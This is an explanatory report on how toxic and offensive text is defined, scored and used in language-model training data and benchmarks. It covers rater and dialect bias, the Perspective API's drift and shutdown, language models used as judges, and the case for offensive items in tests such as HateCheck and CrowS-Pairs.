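# Toxic and offensive text in language-model benchmarks: why it is included, what it does to models, and how it is filtered and released

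## What toxic text is and how it reaches a language model

Language models learn from text written by people, and some of it is abusive. Researchers come across such text by accident in training data, and they also put it into tests on purpose. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) is a public benchmark that measures how well a model predicts text from 546 domains, including academic papers, code and Reddit forums. Three of its 16 sources are collections of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, from Gab (a Twitter alternative with minimal moderation and an alt-right following) and from the "manosphere", a group of forums with a shared masculinist ideology. These collections contain proportionally more hate speech than Wikipedia or Twitter and make up about 5% of the benchmark's text. *Paloma* includes them to measure how well a model predicts text from places where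 toxic language arises.

### What counts as toxic

Most automatic scores are based on a working definition of toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Hate speech is abuse aimed at people because of a group they belong to, such as a religion or ethnicity. Offensive language, the loosest of the usual terms, covers swearing, slurs and crude sexual talk, whether or not it targets anyone.

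Social bias is a slant in how a text or collection of texts treats a group, and it need not appear in any single sentence. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) computed the average sentiment of sentences that mention gender, religion or race in large text collections. For most terms the average was neutral or slightly positive, but sentences with the word "black" in a racial description were more negative in every collection they checked. A model could learn that association from text that contains no slurs.

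These categories don't always overlap. A message to a friend in which every third word is a swear word is offensive language by any word list, but it isn't hate speech, and it isn't toxic in the sense above because nobody will leave the conversation over it. A courteous sentence asserting that members of some religion are dishonest by birth is plainly hate speech, even though it contains no rude words.

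A slur that its targets have reclaimed and use among themselves is harder to classify, because whether it is offensive depends on who is speaking and who is judging. Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, side with scholars who hold that the targets of abuse are best placed to define it. On this view, white researchers should not decide whether a given use of a slur against Black people is offensive.

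News reports sometimes quote abuse in order to report it. Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them, and *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to replies that argue against hate. In one pair of examples, the first text claims that members of a religion are born greedy, and the second repeats the claim and calls it a medieval stereotype. The two texts share their most inflammatory words but have opposite purposes. Perspective, a widely used scoring service, wrongly flagged about a fifth of such replies on its toxicity score and missed more than a third of the hateful statements.

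Well-meant replies can also score as toxic without quoting hateful text. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers (2024)* describes a check on replies that oppose hate, which had scored as surprisingly toxic. Removing the quoted passages and replacing slurs with the word "person" left the results much the same. People who argue against hate are often rude, and rude replies are toxic by definition, whichever side they take.

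### How a model learns from text

A language model is a program that predicts text. It predicts badly at first and is usually improved through pretraining, which Chang and Bergen (2023) describe in *Language Model Behavior*. Developers feed the model an enormous corpus split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. The models that Chang and Bergen surveyed were pretrained on 5 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens.

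Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user supplies (the prompt) and has no built-in tendency to be helpful or civil. If the prompt is the start of an angry forum thread, the most probable continuation is more angry posts. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, and often on human ratings of its own answers, until it responds to requests and declines some of them.

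Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, point out that pretraining accounts for the vast majority of the text a model sees and for most of its knowledge, while the model usually learns the assistant's values only afterwards. Researchers therefore worry particularly about abuse in the pretraining corpus, which can run to a trillion tokens, too many for anyone to read in advance.

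A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. In principle, no model should train on it.

### Four roles for the same post

An abusive post can do four quite different jobs in this process, and it matters which one is under discussion.

Toxic text can be a test prompt that a model continues or answers so that researchers can score its output. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, built such a test from 10,376 web snippets. They cut each snippet where a harmful continuation seemed most likely and had six base models write the rest. Even when the opening was harmless, about one continuation in ten was harmful.

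It can also be text whose predictability researchers measure, which is its role in the benchmark of 4chan and Gab posts. Here the model writes nothing. Researchers run the post through it and record the probability it gave to each token that actually occurred. The usual summary is perplexity: add up the natural logarithms of those probabilities to get ℓ, divide by the number of tokens T, and take

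perplexity = e^(−ℓ/T).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gave every token a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20. Developers use perplexity when they build training data. *Dolma (2024)*, which documents an open pretraining corpus, includes perplexity on the 4chan, Gab and manosphere collections in its comparison of ways to format forum conversations. Low perplexity on 4chan indicates that a model predicts such posts well, but it doesn't show whether the model would write one unprompted.

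The post's third role is as a labelled example. A person or another model labels it toxic or harmless, and a classifier learns from many such examples to tell the two apart. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 texts labelled by GPT-4 and used it to filter pretraining data. Such datasets include offensive text so that a program can find and remove similar text.

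Finally, the post can be pretraining material. The model then learns to predict the post itself, usually with no label marking it as abuse, alongside ordinary text such as recipes and court judgments. Most text of this kind comes from web crawls, especially Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) note in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* that Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

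One web page can take several of these roles. Mendu and colleagues drew three million pages from corpora that developers use for pretraining, had GPT-4o label them, trained a classifier on a selection of them, and took their test prompts from the same pool. Test sets can also end up in pretraining data, because a crawler that finds one on the open web will collect it like any other page.

### Sought and unsought text

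Kirk and colleagues classify harmful text by whether researchers set out to find it. Researchers collect sought text to study it, for instance to train a hate speech classifier or audit a dataset. Unsought text turns up in work on something else, such as grammar or search, typically because the data came from the internet. The distinction depends on the design of the research, so the same 4chan post is sought in a benchmark of fringe forums and unsought in a general web crawl.

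Datasets that deliberately collect toxic text contain a higher proportion of abuse, but the people who handle them know to expect it and can prepare. When toxic text is collected unintentionally, it makes up less of the data, but people are less prepared for it, and modern corpora are too large for them to check in full. Kirk and colleagues argue that whoever creates such a corpus should audit it before release. They also reject avoiding harmful text altogether, because it is a feature of many datasets and of the world, and research on it is a first step towards dealing with it.

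They name three groups whom the text can hurt in the course of research, and one person can belong to more than one of them:

- People whom the data represents. A collection can show a group mostly through stereotypes, or leave its ordinary life out entirely.
- People who work with the data, especially annotators, who read abuse closely and repeatedly in order to label it.
- People who read or review the published research and meet the examples there.

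This list omits users of the finished model because the framework covers research before deployment. HarmCheck, the reporting checklist that Kirk and colleagues propose, has the same scope.

### How much toxic text web corpora contain

In 2023 Elazar and colleagues measured toxic language in ten corpora, most of them used to train models of that time or earlier, such as T5 and LLaMA. The figures are dated but still useful, because the team ran the same two detectors over every corpus and the detectors' results differed.

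One detector was a classifier trained on 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter. It classified each sentence separately and flagged the whole document if any sentence was flagged. The other searched for words from a lexicon of possibly offensive terms.

| Corpus | Documents flagged by classifier | Documents flagged by word list | Median length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 16.47% | 13.8% | 634 |
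| RedPajama | 10.3% | 7.88% | 514 |
| OSCAR | 9.58% | 8.97% | 423 |
| The Pile | 8.27% | 7.67% | 361 |
| mC4 (English) | 6.09% | 0.15% | 397 |
| C4 | 5.75% | 0.01% | 227 |
| S2ORC (academic papers) | 10.52% | 16.55% | 4,538 |

The word list and the classifier differ by a factor of several hundred on C4 because C4's makers had already removed pages that contained words on a blocklist, so a second word list finds almost nothing. The classifier can also react to phrasing, and the text it flags in C4 is some mixture of abuse without listed words and false positives. The gap for mC4, a larger relative of C4, looks similar, though Elazar and colleagues name C4 as the only corpus with an explicit keyword filter for toxicity.

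Academic papers show the reverse pattern, with more hits from the word list than from the classifier. Their length probably explains much of this. If one sentence in a thousand sets off a detector, a web page of ten sentences has a 1% chance of being flagged and a paper of 200 sentences has an 18% chance, even though the writing is equally clean. The percentage of flagged documents is therefore a poor measure of how much of the text is toxic.

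Classifiers' false alarms can also outnumber the harmful documents they correctly flag. In 2026 Minder and colleagues ran the classifier from Maini and colleagues, which rates harm in general from 0 to 5, over Dolma 3, a recent open corpus. It rated 4.7% of documents 3 or above and put 1.0% in the top category, "severe". They then used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, to recheck 975 of the severe documents. It rated 2.7% of them as severe and 61% as benign. Typical false alarms were domain registration records, safety data sheets and source code. If the stronger model's ratings are right, about three in ten thousand documents in the corpus are both flagged as severe and actually severe. The check covered only documents that the classifier had rated 3 or higher, so it gives no estimate of how much harmful text the classifier rated below 3.

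Estimates also depend on how toxic text is defined. Altemir Marinas and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate, based on a sample of 1% of the files, that 2–6% of Common Crawl pages contain hate speech. Mendu and colleagues found toxic content on 4.1% of Common Crawl pages, but their definition includes pornography, self-harm, misinformation and illegal trade. Sexual content alone accounts for 2.2% of pages, while pages that promote hatred or violence account for 0.2%. They count pages that only report or discuss these subjects separately, as "topical", and including those raises the figure for hate and violence only to 1.4%. Their labelling method missed about four in ten of the hateful or violent pages in a hand-labelled test set, but correcting for that would not close the gap with the older estimate.

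A few in a thousand seems to be the better-supported figure for pages that actively promote hatred or violence, because it is based on an attempt to separate promotion from reporting. Mendu and colleagues put the share at 0.3% in C4, which has 365 million documents, so roughly a million such pages remained after the keyword filter was applied.

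## How toxicity is labelled and scored

The classifiers behind these estimates learned from comments that people had rated for toxicity. Their scores therefore reflect the raters' judgements, including any mistakes the raters made because they misread a comment or weren't shown something relevant.

### From ratings to a score

Civil Comments, an archive of comments from news sites, is a common source of such ratings. Raters saw each comment without the one it replied to, and chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". Most comments had four raters. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) counts a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters chose "very toxic" or "toxic", which makes 7.6% of 1.25 million comments toxic.

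Developers can also train a classifier on the fraction of raters who objected, as Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) did in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. If one rater in four calls a comment toxic, the target y is 0.25. The classifier reads the comment and outputs a number p between 0 and 1, and training adjusts it to reduce the penalty

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

For any one comment, the penalty is smallest when the output p equals y, so the output moves towards the share of raters who would object. A score of 0.8 on a new comment means that about eight in ten readers would probably find it toxic. The documentation of Perspective, the most widely used scorer, describes its score the same way, according to a passage a user quoted on GitHub.

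A toxicity score reflects how certain the classifier is that a text is toxic, not how severe the text is. Welbl and colleagues warn that a score of 0.7 does not indicate a more severe text than a score of 0.5. For example, a comment calling a stranger an idiot might score 0.95 because almost everyone would find it rude. A courteous argument for expelling a minority is far worse, but it might divide readers and score 0.5.

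Even when read as a likelihood, a Perspective score can be too high for data in which toxic comments are rare. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, normalised its scores against data in which half the comments were toxic. If a score of 0.9 correctly indicates a 90% chance of toxicity in such data, the same evidence indicates only about a 43% chance where 7.6% of comments are toxic. Researchers usually turn the score into a yes or no at a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.7, and often don't report which one they used.

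### Raters and dialect

African American English (AAE) is a group of dialects common among Black Americans, though not all of them use it and some other people do. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used vocabulary to estimate how likely each tweet was to be AAE in two widely used collections labelled by raters, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. That likelihood correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (r = 0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (r = 0.35). It had almost no correlation with "hate speech" in the smaller one (r = −0.06).

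Next they trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection flagged 46.3% of the AAE tweets that raters had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in white-aligned English. These are errors even by the raters' labels, so the classifier added to any bias the labels already had. When Sap and colleagues ran it on tweets by people who had stated their race, it was about 1.5 times as likely to flag a Black author's tweet as offensive as a white author's.

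The correlations don't prove that raters were wrong, because the AAE tweets in these collections might really have been ruder. The smaller collection began with a search for terms from a hate speech database, so its AAE tweets may not be typical of the dialect. A second experiment is better evidence, because it clearly shows that the label depended on what raters knew about the author. Separate groups of workers rated the same 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, another also saw the likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of AAE tweets as offensive to anyone was 0.55 in the first group and 0.44 in each of the others. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have given lower ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced, so it's hard to say which rating is right.

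*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found systematic racial bias in all of them. The problem also affects how language models are scored. When Welbl and colleagues gave a model tweets to continue, Perspective rated at least one of 25 continuations as toxic for 72% of tweets in African-American English (AAE) and 59% of tweets in white-aligned English. Human raters scored 100 continuations per dialect and gave them nearly equal average toxicity, 0.11 for AAE and 0.10 for white-aligned English. The gap mostly disappeared in the human ratings, although the sample was small and the two measures differ.

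### What raters believe

Raters also disagree because they hold different views. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 Americans rate the same 15 posts. Five were anti-Black, five were in AAE and five contained swear words but no slurs. The participants then answered questions about their politics and attitudes.

People who scored higher on a standard scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist (r = −0.57), which suggests that the scale accounts for about a third of the variation in participants' ratings. Conservatives also rated these posts as less racist (r = −0.44), while people who thought hate speech harmful rated them as more racist (r = 0.53). Traditionalists were more offended by swearing (r = 0.25).

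A second study, with 173 raters, 571 posts and six ratings per post, was more like ordinary dataset labelling. The link between racist beliefs and lower ratings of anti-Black posts appeared again but was weaker. Conservative raters found AAE posts more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. White and Black raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found AAE in either study, although the researchers had expected white raters to find it more offensive.

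They also compared the raters' judgments with Perspective's scores. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of everyone else. This result is suggestive at best, because both correlations are low and the difference between them was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). The evidence that raters' beliefs affect their labels is much stronger than the evidence about whose beliefs Perspective's scores reflect.

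### Diverse raters, disagreement and context

One answer is to recruit a wider range of raters. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, by Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. A dataset labelled without these groups will understate how toxic they find its text. But recruiting by race alone would not have fixed the AAE ratings above, because those differed by the raters' politics and not by their race. Sap and colleagues therefore advise dataset makers to record raters' attitudes as well as their demographics.

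Having a diverse group of raters does little if a majority vote then discards the minority's ratings. If one rater in five belongs to the group under attack and is the only one to recognise the insult, the comment is still labelled "not toxic". Sap and colleagues suggest that researchers model the spread of ratings, or the ratings of particular groups, instead of a single answer. How ratings are combined can also change a scientific result. Yue measured how much more often toxic comments draw toxic replies than other comments do. The ratio was 2.39 when all of each comment's raters voted and 1.63 when only one rater per comment was used.

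Raters can also see more of the conversation. A different set of raters labelled 9,903 of these replies after reading the comment each one answered, and with their labels the same ratio rose from 2.48 to 3.36. Context can make text look better or worse. It lets raters distinguish a counterspeaker who quotes a slur from the person who used it first, and information about dialect made raters more lenient towards AAE. But including context reduces privacy, because the datasets then hold more personal information about speakers and their targets.

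### Perspective as the shared instrument

Perspective is an API that lets other programs send text and receive scores. Google announced its launch in *When computers learn to swear*, as a way to help news sites find abuse among millions of comments. It also scores text for insults, threats and other attributes, and Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists 18 supported languages.

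Researchers first adopted the Perspective API because it was free, fast and made by Google, and later because other researchers were using it. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) still uses it to grade models, and gives its credibility in academic research as one reason.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Eighteen were general critiques, and they sorted the other 223 by use:

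| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a baseline when testing toxicity or hate speech detectors | 83 |
| To evaluate language models | 61 |
| To measure online discussion in social science | 50 |
| To filter pretraining data | 29 |

In the last three groups, 140 papers in all, Perspective was the measuring instrument, so its errors passed directly into the findings.

Hartmann and colleagues found that many papers used the tool in ways it could not support, such as treating toxicity scores as measurements of hate speech or political incivility. On tweets by members of the US Congress, the tool's best F1 score against human labels for incivility was 0.33. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of target texts that are found, and a perfect detector scores 1. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 for toxicity, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. ISI's *Uncovering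 a German Toxic Language Bias in Google's AI Tool* reports an error in the other direction, with German tweets scoring 8.5% higher on average than their English translations.

Outsiders can measure these disparities but can't trace their causes, because Jigsaw did not document who the raters were. The published definition requires text to be both rude and likely to drive someone away, but the rating instructions let raters apply the label if only one of these was true.

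### When the scorer changes

Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without keeping old versions available or announcing every change. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring old text, starting with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that models continue. In the published scores, which dated from before September 2020, 21,744 openings scored as toxic. By February 2023, that number had fallen to 11,676.

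Many of the changes were improvements. A sentence about an Indonesian football club whose name includes an English sexual word dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, and the start of a sentence about arthropods dropped from 0.84 to 0.11. Some compound swear words that the old version had missed now scored high. Even with these improvements, researchers can't compare the new scores with the old ones.

The standard test result is expected maximum toxicity. A model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, the scorer rates them all, and researchers take the highest score for each prompt and average these over the prompts:

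expected maximum toxicity = average over prompts of max(s₁, …, s₂₅).

Because only the highest of 25 scores counts, one false alarm is enough to raise a prompt's score. According to Pozzobon's own summary of the work, GPT-3's expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts was 0.75 when RealToxicityPrompts came out and 0.62 after the same prompts and continuations were rescored. Anyone who compared a new model's recent score of 0.62 with the published 0.75 would have credited the model with an improvement that came entirely from changes in the scorer.

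HELM, a public benchmark that adds new models over time, made comparisons of this kind. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its 37 models when HELM was about six months old. The share of outputs classed as toxic changed for 13 models, which moved 24 models in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The models were so close together that this small drop was enough to move it 12 places, which is a reason to distrust small differences in these rankings even when the scorer stays the same.

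Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their models' outputs with the date of scoring, and to rescore older outputs before comparing anything with them. For benchmarks that keep growing, they suggest rescoring a fixed control set whenever a model is added. If the control set's scores change, all the earlier results need rescoring too.

### One tool for labelling, filtering and grading

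Using the same scorer at several stages creates a different problem. Researchers have used Perspective to label training data for other classifiers, to filter pretraining corpora, and then to grade the resulting models. If Perspective wrongly scores a word as toxic, the filter removes harmless text containing that word, the model learns to avoid it, and the model's toxicity score improves. Polite hate speech that Perspective misses stays in the corpus, and Perspective misses similar text when grading the model's output.

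Toxicity scores can mislead when the same classifier filters the training data and grades the model. Welbl and colleagues filtered a web corpus with Perspective, trained models on what remained and graded them with Perspective. They chose it as the filter because it most closely matched the target of the automatic evaluation. With the strictest filter, the share of toxic prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation fell from 87% to 41%.

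Human raters agreed that the detoxified models were less toxic overall. But after the strongest measures, the raters judged most of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Of the most strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Once most of the abusive text is gone, many of the remaining high scores are scorer errors, and pushing the score lower mainly trains the model to avoid text that the scorer wrongly marks as toxic.

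Using a second classifier gives some protection, but less than it appears to if both classifiers were trained on similar ratings. Welbl and colleagues filtered their models' outputs with a separate classifier so that Perspective would not both filter and grade them, but they had trained that classifier on Civil Comments, whose raters chose from much the same answers as Perspective's. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on data released by Jigsaw, which developed Perspective. Such tools may agree only because their training data came from the same source.

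### The closure of Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that Perspective will run until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking new requests for access in February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It says AI has advanced and demand for a standalone service of this kind has fallen. After the closure, nobody will be able to rescore old outputs with Perspective, so published results that depend on it can't be checked or extended on the same scoring scale.

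To preserve something of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The release contains only scores and record identifiers, so users have to get the texts from the original datasets, some of which restrict access or have lost records. Users can make comparisons with this fixed set of past scores, but they can't use it to score a new model's output.

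They also set out ten requirements for a replacement, five technical and five about governance:

| Requirement | What the replacement should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Tie every result to a fixed version of the model, data and metric |
| Validity | State what it measures and where that measurement stops applying |
| Contextuality | Take in the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
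| Uncertainty | Give scores that reflect how far people agree |
| Multilinguality | Report performance separately for each language |
| Independence | Be open-source, vendor-independent and separate from what it evaluates |
| Transparency | Open its weights, training data and rating instructions to audit |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with affected communities and preserve their disagreements |
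| Accountability | Publish regular independent audits and the changes that follow |
| Sustainability | Draw funds from several institutions, so that no single exit ends it |

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier meets even the first two requirements. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, is free, but OpenAI can change the underlying model without notice, which is how the problems with Perspective began. The requirements are also untested, and some conflict. For instance, a tool that accounts for speakers and conversations needs personal data, which is hard to open to audit.

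### Language models as judges

Many researchers now ask a general language model to rate toxicity. They can supply a definition and ask directly about severity, which Perspective's toxicity score doesn't measure. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about US immigration, gives this as its main reason for using language models. In that study, an OpenAI model's ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with human ratings, and a small Google model's had a correlation of 0.72.

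*Optimus* (2025) reports a larger advantage in yes-or-no classification. Its best classifiers, built on Meta's Llama 2 chat models, used the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests as a signal of toxicity. They reached an average F1 of 90.3%, against 74.5% for OpenAI's moderation service and 70% for Perspective.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) make the broadest comparison in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* They had 15 people rate each of 521 sentences for toxicity from 1 to 7, then tested ten language models as judges with three prompts and four rating scales. The models' average ratings differed from the human ratings by 0.16 points, compared with 0.82 for Perspective and 1.03 for Detoxify. Part of that gap arises because Perspective scores how likely a text is to be toxic, and the comparison converts that score to a scale of how toxic the text is. The test sentences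 also came from a language model, Grok 4.1, and real abuse may be harder to judge.

The judge's set-up also affects toxicity scores. A scale from −3 to 3 led the models to overrate toxicity by 0.31 points on average, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" instead of the midpoint. Detailed prompts with examples reduced the average error from 0.21 to 0.12 points. The choice of model made the most difference, so a toxicity result is almost impossible to interpret without the judge's name, version and prompt.

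These averages can hide systematic errors. Yue found that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, treats the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Among comments that the crowd had rated non-toxic, it flagged 12% of those without "you" or a similar word and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. Haiku also flagged a friendly recommendation to look at an article, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". All seven language models in the study had this bias to some degree.

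Haiku was more likely to label a comment toxic if it addressed someone, and replies deeper in a thread do this more often. As a result, toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply by Haiku's labels, but fell by 0.12 points by the crowd's. Changing "you" to the third person removed two thirds of the false rise, while showing Haiku the comment being answered increased it.

A judge's overall accuracy does not show whether it will get a trend right. Yue shows algebraically that the trend in a judge's labels equals the trend in human labels multiplied by the judge's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, plus two terms for how those rates vary with depth. Errors spread evenly over a conversation only shrink the trend, but errors that increase with depth can create one. When asked for ratings from 0 to 100, Haiku agreed with the crowd better than Google's Gemma 3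 did, but Haiku got the direction of the trend wrong and Gemma got it right.

This bias may matter less for grading chatbots, since Haiku did not show it on dialogues between people and chatbots. Grading could still be circular, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o supplied labels for the pretraining filters described earlier. If related models also grade the results, their shared mistakes will be as hard to see as Perspective's were.

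Keeping some human ratings in every study is the best available safeguard. Yue's method has people label a sample of comments, weighted towards those that affect the result most, and uses these labels to correct the model's predictions for the rest. In simulated audits, a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend across 1.25 million comments.

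## The case for putting offensive text in a benchmark

A toxicity scorer needs text to score, so anyone who tests for toxicity has to collect abuse, write it, or get a model to produce it. Researchers who do this deliberately rely on four claims:

1. Language models and detectors meet abusive text in use, or produce it.
2. Researchers can't measure a tendency without inputs that reveal it.
3. Masked, milder or machine-written substitutes measure something else.
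4. The measurement does more good than collecting and publishing the text does harm.

The argument needs all four claims to be true. The claim about use is fairly safe, especially for detectors. The claim about substitutes is stronger for masking than for machine-written text. The claim about benefit holds for some benchmarks but not others.

### Abuse in ordinary use

Offensive text is easiest to justify in benchmarks for hate speech detectors, which have to classify posts that might be hateful. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a test for these detectors, after interviewing 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations, most of which monitor and report online hate. Most of the interviewees had themselves been targets of online hate. Several complained that moderation systems flag people who quote abuse to condemn it.

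The case for including offensive text in benchmarks for models that write depends on what those models produce. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) designed *RealToxicityPrompts* to resemble autocomplete, where a person writes half a sentence and the model finishes it. They scored sentences from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and took 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale. They cut each sentence in half and had a model write 25 continuations of the first half, each up to 20 tokens long.

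They report expected maximum toxicity, which is the average of each prompt's worst score, and the share of prompts that led to at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. For GPT-3, that share was 87% on toxic prompts and 50% on the rest. Some harmless prompts drew highly toxic text from every model tested, often because they contained an opening quotation mark or stopped partway through a stock phrase. These models are now of historical interest, but Mendu and colleagues found broadly similar results in a more recent test.

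If every harmless prompt carried the same risk, a 2.7% chance of toxicity per continuation would be enough to produce the 50% figure over 25 attempts, because 1 − 0.973²⁵ ≈ 0.5. Whether 2.7% is low depends on the product. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google language model, notes that even one toxic suggestion in 100 is likely to be very problematic for an application.

One objection is that these prompts don't resemble real use. Gehman and colleagues oversampled toxic sentences because they are rare online, so their figures measure how a model responds to such text, not how often it will receive it. If one prompt in a thousand is toxic, nearly all of a model's toxic output will come from harmless prompts, even at GPT-3's rates. This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a forecast, but a weaker reason to leave toxic prompts out, because a failure that is rare for the average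 user can be common for someone whose community is under attack.

Today's assistants, unlike base models, decline many abusive requests, but people also give them abusive text to translate, summarise or moderate. Researchers now have them rate abusive comments by the thousand, so a model can read a lot of abuse even if it rarely writes any.

### What clean inputs would miss

HateCheck shows most directly why a test needs offensive items. Its 3,728 short cases fall into 29 categories, each testing one ability. Eighteen categories contain hateful text, and the other 11 contain harmless text that looks similar, such as a reclaimed slur or a denial of a hateful claim. Röttger and colleagues wrote most cases from templates with a slot for one of seven groups of people, such as women, Muslims or disabled people. Five annotators checked each case, and the team kept only those where at least four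 agreed with the intended label.

They tested two classifiers of their own and two commercial ones, Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The commercial results, in percent correct, include:

| Kind of text | Correct label | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit expressions of hatred | Hateful | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Direct threats | Hateful | 100.0 | 4.5 |
| Hate expressed with a slur | Hateful | 66.0 | 50.0 |
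| Reclaimed slurs | Not hateful | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Neutral statements that name a group | Not hateful | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Denials of a hateful claim | Not hateful | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Replies that quote hate to denounce it | Not hateful | 15.6 | 79.8 |

To expose a detector's errors, a benchmark needs both hateful text and harmless text that resembles it, and both kinds have to contain offensive words. SiftNinja flags almost nothing that doesn't contain a slur, so it looks perfect on a test made up only of neutral statements. Perspective looks perfect when tested only on threats, but adding the harmless text shows that it also flags statements that object to hate.

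This clarity limits HateCheck to clear cases. Röttger and colleagues left out humour, for instance, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. A detector can therefore pass every test and still do badly on the posts that moderators argue about.

A model can favour a stereotype without writing anything rude, so testing for stereotypes needs a different design. Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) paid American crowdworkers to write the sentence pairs in *CrowS-Pairs*, which differ only in the group they describe. One sentence is about a group historically disadvantaged in the United States and usually expresses a stereotype about it. The other makes the same statement about a contrasting group, so "old" might become "young". The team kept 1,508 pairs covering nine kinds of bias.

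The test measures which sentence a model finds more probable. It was designed for models such as BERT, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides. Researchers hide one shared word at a time, record the probability that the model gives it, and add up the logarithms:

score(S) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | all the other words in S)

Here u₁, u₂ and so on are the words that the two sentences share. The words that name the group stay visible and don't count towards the score. Otherwise a model might score a sentence about John higher than one about Shaniqua only because John is a more common name. The final result is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotypical sentence scores higher, and a model with no preference should get 50%. BERT got 60.5%, and two later models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, got 64.1% and 67.0%.

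A test for stereotyping has to include stereotypes, but including them isn't enough to make the test good. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues examined four benchmarks built from contrasting sentences, including CrowS-Pairs, and found that they often left unclear what they measured and relied on unstated assumptions about what a stereotype is.

Some sentence pairs in CrowS-Pairs don't isolate the stereotype they are meant to test. One contrasts people from the Middle East with people from "the Canada". Any competent English model will give "the" a low probability before "Canada", and the scoring counts this as a preference for the stereotype. In another pair, a rider grips his reins on seeing members of the Ku Klux Klan, and his name suggests that he is Black in one sentence and white in the other. A model that gives the sentence with the Black rider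 a higher probability may only have learned whom the Klan attacked. Nangia and colleagues, who created the dataset, point out the problem with the Klan pair and count 23 others that don't isolate a stereotype.

New workers also checked 100 random pairs and accepted 80. Suppose that in the other 20, any model would choose the stereotype for reasons unrelated to bias. An unbiased model would then choose the stereotype in 40 of the 80 sound pairs and all 20 faulty ones, and score 60%, almost exactly BERT's result. That worst case is unlikely, but it means a score of 60% is weak evidence of bias on its own.

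Nangia and colleagues warn developers not to train language models on the dataset, because that would defeat its purpose of measuring what the models learned elsewhere. They also warn against using a good score to claim that a model is free of bias, since the pairs cover only some American stereotypes.

Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues (2025) addressed the American focus in *SHADES* by gathering stereotypes from 37 regions and translating them into 16 languages. They paired every statement with a template so that others can generate new test items. They found that how models recognise and reflect stereotypes differs significantly between models and between languages.

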